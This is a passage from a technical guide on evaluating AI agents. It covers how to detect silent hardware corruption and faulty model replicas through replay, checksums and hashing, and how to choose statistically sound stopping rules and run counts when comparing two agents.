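Here X is the suspect software's output, Z is the trusted software's output at the same precision, Y is the trusted software's output at full precision, and the bars denote the size of the difference. A ratio near 1 means rounding can explain the difference. Ekka looks for the first part of the model where the ratio rises and stays high. On a benchmark of real bugs, its first diagnosis was correct 80% of the time, and each case cost about $30 on average.

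Running on different hardware can also expose a software bug that affects only one platform. Anthropic serves Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. When its engineers isolated the 2025 TPU compiler bug in a short piece of code, the same code gave correct results on CPUs.

### Finding a bad replica by scores or by replay

An evaluator can find a faulty replica by comparing its score with another replica's. The formula for comparing two agents applies, with single attempts in place of runs. When accuracy is near 50%, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9,800 independent attempts on each replica. If eight replicas share a 500-question test, each answers about 62 questions per run, so 9,800 attempts would take 157 runs. Giving both replicas the same questions can reduce this number. With a within-question variance of 0.1, 3,920 attempts per replica would be enough.

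Replay needs far fewer attempts. To lower a replica's score from 50% to 48%, a fault has to spoil at least 4% of its answers. If the evaluator replays the replica's answers on healthy machines with fixed arithmetic, each replay has at least a 4% chance of revealing a difference. With 74 replays, the chance of finding at least one difference is 95%.

The replay has to run on a different machine. Some of the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied gave a wrong result in every replay, and if a chip makes exactly the same error twice, comparing its two results won't reveal it. If two machines give different results, the evaluator needs a third to find out which is wrong.

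Exact comparison also worked better in ByteDance's training experiments. When Zheng and colleagues injected faults, watching the loss revealed 16% of them, after an average of 127 training steps. Their replay system, SDCHunter, found 91%, after an average of three steps.

Allowing small differences between machines, instead of fixing the arithmetic, made bugs harder to locate in a test by Zhou and colleagues. The test used 20 bugs that their OpGuard system had located by exact comparison. Without fixed arithmetic, the system found the same location for only 7 of them with a tolerance of 0.001, and for 10 with a tolerance of 0.00001. The system misses small errors if the tolerance is too loose and flags harmless rounding if it is too tight.

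Even with fixed arithmetic, a mismatch can come from a software bug or a setting that someone forgot to fix, as well as from a defective chip. When engineers first use OpGuard on a new model, they typically find 2 to 10 harmless differences, such as leftover numbers in unused memory. They can usually rule out each in a few minutes. OpGuard has also found 21 machines with silent corruption, all of which had passed the manufacturers' health checks.

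### How SDCHunter narrows the search

SDCHunter starts when engineers notice a symptom, such as a spike in the loss or an unexplained crash. It works in two phases because checking every calculation on every GPU would be far too slow. Creating a hash, a short fingerprint of a result, after every kernel adds 684% to the running time, while creating one only where GPUs exchange results adds 4.3%.

The first phase finds the group of machines that contains the fault. A large training job has many copies of the model, each on its own group of GPUs. SDCHunter reloads the last checkpoint, divides the groups into two halves and gives both halves the same data, so each group should calculate numbers identical to those of its counterpart in the other half. It then compares hashes of the results that each stage of the model passes to the next. If two groups disagree and there is no majority, another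 group on spare machines repeats the work. Engineers remove the faulty group, and training can resume within an hour.

In the second phase, SDCHunter finds the GPU by repeating the suspicious training step on the faulty group and on a healthy one, this time hashing every intermediate result. The first mismatch shows which calculation went wrong and which GPU performed it. SDCHunter then replays the same work many times on that GPU to confirm the fault. This takes less than an hour and doesn't delay the training job.

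In tests on 128 and 512 GPUs, SDCHunter increased running time by 1.1% to 3.9%. It has found 40 defective GPUs at ByteDance. Zheng and colleagues report that it detected 100% of confirmed defective GPUs, but these were probably the same 40 it had found, so the 91% from the injection experiment is a better guide. SDCHunter starts searching only after a visible symptom, and an evaluation with a slightly low score may not have one.

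### How Aegis checks calculations as they happen

Aegis runs lightweight checks during training, even without a symptom, and verifies anything suspicious later. Lei and colleagues call this design "sense-then-verify".

One of the cheap checks is a checksum for matrix multiplication. Suppose a chip multiplies these two matrices:

| First matrix | Second matrix | Correct product |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
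| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

The top row of the product adds up to 41. A shortcut to the same total is to add up each row of the second matrix, which gives 11 and 15, and multiply these sums by the top row of the first matrix: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41. If the chip calculates 23 instead of 22, the top row adds up to 42 and the two totals disagree.

Rounding also makes the totals differ slightly, so Aegis raises an alarm only when the difference exceeds a threshold. It adds up the product while the numbers are still in 32-bit form, before the chip rounds them to 16 bits. In tests on the rounded numbers, errors had to be about 10,000 times larger for the checksum to detect them as reliably. Aegis also raises the threshold after an alarm and lowers it after a period without alarms.

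The other low-overhead check uses calculations that training performs twice anyway. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them in the backward pass. Aegis keeps a fingerprint of the original result and compares it with the recalculated one. On working hardware, the two must match exactly.

When a checksum looks suspicious, Aegis saves the small part of the data it needs to repeat the calculation, such as one row of a matrix. It waits until the GPU is idle, repeats the calculation and compares the two results bit by bit. A mismatch confirms the error, and the engineers can remove the GPU and restart from an earlier checkpoint. This test could miss an error that repeats exactly. Aegis reduces this risk by comparing checksum differences between copies of the model and warning about extreme values.

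With all its checks on, Aegis slowed training by an average of 1.6% to 2.4%, depending on the type of checksum, compared with 0.86% when it used sampling in production.

### What would work for inference

Aegis's most productive check is the hardest to apply to inference. It caught 12 of the 18 incidents because training already repeats a calculation during the backward pass. Inference has no backward pass, so the company running the model would have to pay for the second calculation. One of Aegis's checks on the attention mechanism also needs the backward pass.

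Checksums can be used in inference, but they add more overhead there. Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, measured a slowdown of about 6% to 13%. *Not All Errors Are Equal* suggests reducing the slowdown by protecting only some of the layers, since the model corrects many errors by itself.

Altenbernd and colleagues propose a check that takes less computation, based on the largest number that a matrix multiplication can produce. No entry in the product can exceed the length of the first matrix's longest row times the length of the second matrix's longest column, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example above, these lengths are 5 and 10, so no entry can be larger than 50. The check would miss a 23 in place of 22, but it would catch a number in the thousands.

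This check slowed inference by less than 5% and found 99% as many injected faults as checksums did in ordinary models. In the part of a mixture-of-experts model that chooses the experts, where small errors matter more, it found only 55% as many. The 99% figure may overstate how well the check finds real defects. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped random bits, which can create enormous numbers, but about half of the wrong values in Tung and colleagues' chip simulations were zeros, which can never exceed the check's limit.

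SDCHunter's method transfers more easily, because a service with several replicas already has the copies the method needs. The operator can send the same prompt to two replicas and compare their answers, then compare intermediate results if the answers differ. Making the arithmetic reproducible slowed ByteDance's training by less than 0.01%, but it slows inference more: Thinking Machines Lab's test took at least 1.6 times as long with it as without it.

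The replay should also start from the original prompt. Altenbernd and colleagues found that errors can persist in the cache of intermediate results and affect later tokens. A replay that reused this cache would start with the same error.

### What an evaluator can do

An evaluator who controls the servers should record which replica handled each attempt or, for an agent, each call to the model. If a replica later proves faulty, the evaluator can discard every attempt that used it, right or wrong, and repeat those attempts on other replicas. Unlike rerunning crashed attempts, this doesn't favour successes, as long as the choice of replica didn't depend on the question or on how the attempt was going.

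The evaluator can also rotate the questions, so that each goes to a different replica in each run. With eight replicas and eight runs, every replica answers every question once. A faulty replica then affects at most one of the eight attempts at each question, and the evaluator can compare the replicas on identical questions. With 500 questions and a within-question variance of 0.1, eight runs would usually reveal a replica whose score was 4.2 points too low. Such a replica would lower the overall score by about 0.5 points. Where possible, the runs should also use separate clusters, in case the replicas share hardware.

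To find smaller faults, the evaluator can run the test with fixed arithmetic and replay a random sample of answers on different machines. Replaying 74 answers from each of eight replicas takes 592 replays, slightly more than one extra run of a 500-question test. This is enough to find a fault that spoils 4% of a replica's answers, but finding one that spoils 1% would take 299 replays per replica. The sample should come from the evaluation itself, because many faults appear only with particular calculations and numbers. For an agent, the evaluator can replay individual model calls with the recorded tool results.

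Another check is to record the exact text that several trusted machines produce for a set of prompts. The evaluator then sends those prompts to every replica at intervals during the evaluation and compares their responses with the recorded text. This catches errors that grading the answers would miss, because a model can make an error and still answer correctly. Outputs recorded from a separate implementation can also reveal serious software bugs, although the text won't always match exactly because of rounding. The prompts test only the calculations they use, and the evaluator has to record new outputs whenever the software changes.

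An outside evaluator who uses an API usually can't do most of this, because they can't see or choose which replica answers, or control how it does the arithmetic. They can still send questions with known answers, but they can compare only the scores, because healthy machines also produce different text for the same question.

The evaluator can rotate hardware only roughly, by repeating the evaluation through another company that serves the same model. This would have helped with the bug that put Thai characters into Claude's replies, which affected Anthropic's own API but not the versions on Amazon's and Google's cloud services. For the other checks, the evaluator has to ask the developer to keep records of the replicas and replay a sample of answers chosen by the evaluator.

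## When to stop repeating, with a worked example

An evaluator who isn't sure how many runs they need may run two agents once each, calculate an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the difference, and keep adding a run of each agent until the interval no longer includes zero. If the agents are equally good, an evaluator who does this will wrongly conclude that one is better much more than 5% of the time.

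### Why checking after every run misleads

Suppose the agents are equally good. Every check then has a 5% chance of showing a lead, and the evaluator stops at the first one that does. *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, gives figures that Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published in 1969 for equally spaced checks:

| Number of checks | Chance of at least one false lead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
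| 100 | 37.4% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% |

Five tests on separate data would give a 23% chance of at least one false lead. The chance for five checks is lower because each check reuses the data from the ones before it. An evaluator who keeps checking indefinitely is certain to see a false lead eventually.

Stopping early also exaggerates real leads. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a lead after one run of each agent has to exceed 4.2 points to be significant. If the true lead is 2 points, an evaluator who stops at that stage because the lead is significant will overestimate it by a factor of at least two.

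Leaderboards have the same problem when people check them as results arrive. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranking 200 times. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of the simulations.

### Four rules for stopping

The simplest remedy is to choose the number of runs beforehand with the power formula and test once, at the end. The evaluator can estimate σ, the standard deviation of single-run scores, from a small pilot of two or three runs, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. The evaluator should use the pilot only to measure the noise, without looking at which agent is ahead. With σ = 1.5 points and a target difference of 2 points, the formula gives 9 runs of each agent. Adding nine more because the result was borderline would raise the chance of a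 false lead from 5% to about 8%.

An evaluator who wants to check along the way can schedule the checks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each one. This is the method of Pocock boundaries, common in clinical trials. After R runs of each agent, the evaluator stops if the lead exceeds

c × σ√(2/R)

The multiplier c replaces the usual 1.96 and is 2.18 for two checks, 2.29 for three and 2.41 for five. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports that the usual 5% threshold at each of ten checks gives a false positive rate of nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% brings the rate back to 5%.

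Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, has no schedule. After each pair of runs, the evaluator compares how well two hypotheses explain the results: that the new agent leads by the target difference δ, or that it doesn't lead at all. If S is the sum of its leads over R pairs of runs, the likelihood ratio is

e^((S − Rδ/2) × δ/(2σ²))

The evaluator accepts the lead when this ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and rejects it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), where α is the chance of accepting a false lead and β is the chance of missing a real one. With α = 5% and β = 20%, the limits are 16 and 0.21. For the two agents above, the evaluator can apply the rule by hand by adding up the leads, subtracting 1 point for every pair of runs, and stopping when the total goes above 6.2 or below −3.5.

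The last option is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every check, however many there are. The evaluator can stop at any time for any reason. For the difference between two averages, one standard formula for the half-width is

√(2σ²(R + m) × ln((R + m)/(mα²))) / R

The evaluator fixes the constant m beforehand, and its value determines when the interval is tightest. With m = 2, the interval after 9 runs is ±2.2 points, compared with ±1.4 for an ordinary interval.

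The table compares the rules when σ = 1.5 and the target is 2 points. The numbers are runs per agent, and the averages are approximate.

| Rule | Maximum | Average if the true lead is 2 points | Average if there is no lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Three planned checks, after 4, 8 and 12 runs | 12 | 8 | almost 12 |
| Wald's test | no limit | 6 | 4 |
| Confidence sequence | no limit | 11 | usually never stops |

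Wald's test looks best partly because it determines only whether the new agent is better, which a fixed plan could do with 7 runs. If the true lead is 1 point, halfway between the two hypotheses, Wald's test takes longer than that fixed plan, needing about 8 runs on average.

With so few runs, checking early saves few of them unless the lead turns out to be much larger than the target. If the true lead is 5 points, an evaluator with three planned checks will almost always stop after 4 runs. For two similar agents, a fixed number of runs is simpler and takes about as many runs in total.

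### Sequential methods for language models

Several papers from 2026 apply these rules to language models. Most of them stop an evaluation partway through its questions, whereas the rules above stop after a number of complete runs. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) used Pocock's method on a leaderboard of 206 models that can interpret images, checking the results after every 100 questions. Stopping once the interval had narrowed to ±2.5 points cut the cost of the full evaluation by 80%.

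Savings that large are possible because the leaderboard combines 31 benchmarks. For a score near 50%, even an ordinary confidence interval needs about 1,540 questions to reach ±2.5 points, so an agent test with 500 tasks would run out of tasks before reaching that precision.

Confidence sequences often rely on an imaginary bet. In the simplest form of Khosravi and Huo's method, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets a fixed fraction of what they have on the first model before each question. If that fraction is 25%, the money grows by a quarter when only the first model is right, shrinks by a quarter when only the second is right, and otherwise stays the same. If the first model is no better than the second, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so reaching 20 is good evidence that the first model is better. To test for a lead in either direction, the evaluator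 raises the target to 40 units and adds another gambler, who bets on the second model.

A test that lets you stop at any time is stricter than a single planned test. Suppose two models disagree on 105 of 500 questions. In a single planned test, one model must win at least 63 of those disagreements. In the betting test, averaged over the five stakes that Khosravi and Huo use by default, it must win at least 69. If the first model wins 60, its gambler ends with about 1.6 units.

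Kotawala (2026) found in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that this kind of guarantee roughly doubled the threshold for a significant difference. The practical effect was small on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions. Of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten, four were too small to detect reliably with a single planned test and five with continuous checking.

Choosing questions carefully can reduce the number an evaluator needs, but this doesn't always help with agents. *CELEUS* (2026) reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated questions than other methods. However, it uses the model's answers to the whole set to select those questions, so it reduces only the marking, and the model must still answer every question. For an agent, running the tasks usually costs more than marking them. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation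 of Large Language Models*, used earlier models' results to pick informative questions, and found that picking at random sometimes worked better.

Random order also matters because agents finish short tasks first, so a score calculated halfway through a run may reflect mostly easy tasks. An evaluator who wants to stop partway has to draw the order at random and wait for every attempt up to the stopping point to finish.

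Testers can also apply Wald's method to repeated attempts at one task. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) used it to check whether an agent had become worse after an update, and reports that the method cut the number of attempts by 78%. Besides "pass" and "fail", the software has a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when there isn't yet enough evidence for either.

### How many repeats evaluators use

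Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the company, which tests and ranks AI models, calculates its main index. The November 2026 version combines nine evaluations:

| Repeats | Evaluations (number of questions or tasks) |
|---|---|
| 1 | AA-Omniscience (3,000), HLE-Diamond (1,000), AutomationBench-AA (657), AA-Briefcase (91) |
| 3 | FrontierCode 2.0 (132), Terminal-Bench-Science (70), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (66) |
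| 5 | GDP.pdf (100), CritPt v2 hard subset (40) |

Repeating smaller tests more times makes sense if the aim is a stable score on those exact questions. AA-Briefcase is an exception, probably because its tasks are so long. They come from simulated projects with thousands of files, and an agent can take up to 500 turns on each task.

Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and on a set of competition maths problems. It uses 8 runs for an easier maths test. Its main chart shows one standard error either side of the score, or about 68% confidence rather than 95%.

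Repeating an evaluation does little to resolve a difference in method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 55% on GPQA Diamond across Epoch's 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points, while Anthropic had reported 65%. Epoch attributes the gap to different evaluation settings.

Neither organisation describes a check for silent hardware errors in its account of these tests. Artificial Analysis retries API failures up to 30 times and reviews any questions that still fail, but a corrupted answer that arrives normally would not trigger a retry. Epoch publishes logs of most of its runs, but a plausible wrong answer would not stand out in them. Both test many models through other companies' APIs, so they cannot replay those runs.

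Longer tasks make every repeat more expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that one attempt at a complex agent task costs $5 to $15. At that price, 100 attempts at each of 50 tasks would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

Tests with long tasks also tend to have fewer tasks, so they need more runs. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would be about 4.1 points on 66 equally variable tasks. Detecting a 2-point difference between two agents would then take 67 runs of each instead of 9. Three runs of each could reliably detect only a gap of about 9 points or more.

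### Planning a comparison of two agents

Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a 2-point difference between two agents on the same 500 tasks. They assume a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, so they plan 9 runs of each agent. The evaluator controls the servers and has three separate pools of 64 GPUs each. Suppose also that each run takes 2,000 GPU-hours, or about 31 hours on one pool.

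The 18 runs use 36,000 GPU-hours. At the rate ByteDance's Aegis system recorded, the evaluator should expect about 0.02 incidents of silent corruption. But if one GPU in a thousand is defective, there is a 17% chance that the three pools include at least one defective GPU, which could be much worse than average. So the low expected number of incidents is not a good reason to skip hardware checks.

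Visible failures are far more common. At an error rate of 2.1%, which Anthropic measured with a moderate memory limit, about 10 attempts crash in each run and 189 across the whole comparison. If crashes affected only one agent and the evaluator scored them as zero, a true score of 60% would fall by 1.3 points, which is most of the difference the evaluator is trying to detect. Before the first run, the evaluator should write down which failed attempts they will rerun and which they will count against the agent.

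The evaluator then assigns three runs of each agent to every pool, alternating between the agents. If each agent had its own pool, a fault that lowered every score on one pool by 2 points would look exactly like a real difference between the agents. When both agents run on every pool, the same fault lowers both averages by about 0.7 points and mostly cancels out of the comparison. If the fault lowers one agent's scores by 2 points and the other's by only 1, because the first makes more calls to the model, the measured difference shifts by 0.3 points.

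This arrangement also lets the evaluator compare the pools. With six scores from each pool, the evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting that one pool is 2.1 points worse than the other two. Detecting smaller faults requires replaying model calls. For a 95% chance of finding a fault that damages 1% of calls, the evaluator needs to replay 299 randomly chosen calls from each pool on a different pool. At about 31 calls per attempt, the comparison includes roughly 280,000 calls, and the 897 replays equal about 0.3% of that total.

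Most of the extra compute goes to making the answers repeatable. If that slows the servers by 4% to 17%, as in the tests of Detent, the 18 runs need an extra 1,400 to 6,100 GPU-hours. A method that uses less compute is to run the evaluation normally, then send the sampled calls to both the original pool and another one with fixed arithmetic. This tests the machines instead of the recorded answers, so it can miss a fault that comes and goes.

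The evaluator can monitor crashes and the results of replays throughout, as long as the scores don't influence how they respond. Investigating the hardware only after a disappointing score risks inflating the average. If the evaluator always found a reason to discard the lowest of one agent's nine runs, that agent's average would rise by about 0.3 points even on perfect hardware.

Suppose the two agents' final averages are 62.1% and 60.0%. The first agent leads by 2.1 points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 3.5, so it is better on these 500 tasks. Its lead on new tasks is less certain. If the gap between the agents varies from task to task as much as in the earlier example with d = 0.03, the interval for new tasks is about 0.0 to 4.2 points.

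### Changing one assumption at a time

The table shows how the plan changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Plan | Runs of each agent | Total GPU-hours | Expected silent incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 9 | 36,000 | 0.02 |
| Ten times as many silent faults | 9 | 36,000 | 0.19 |
| Target difference of 1 point | 36 | 144,000 | 0.07 |
| One pool instead of three | 9 | 36,000 | 0.02 |

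If silent faults were ten times as common, the chance of at least one incident would be 17%. The evaluator might have to replace a run, but the comparison would still need only 9 valid runs of each agent. Even at a hundred times the original rate, the evaluator would expect only about two incidents. It makes more sense to spend extra money on replaying more calls than on additional runs.

Reducing the target to 1 point quadruples the number of runs and makes every other source of error more important. A 1.3-point bias from crashes would now be larger than the difference the evaluator wants to detect. For agents that score about 60%, keeping that bias below 0.2 points requires crash rates that differ by no more than about 0.3 percentage points. Running 36 times doesn't reduce this bias, so the evaluator also has to match the agents' memory limits and other conditions closely.

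With only one pool, the number of runs stays the same but they take 23 days instead of 8. The chance of including a defective GPU falls from 17% to 6% because there are fewer GPUs, but a fault can now affect every run. If the fault lowers one agent's score by 2 points and the other's by 1, the comparison is off by 1 point instead of 0.3. Alternating the agents becomes more important, because otherwise a GPU that fails in the third week would lower the score of only the agent that ran last. The evaluator has no second pool for replaying the few hundred sampled calls, and should rent enough GPUs elsewhere to hold one replica of each model.
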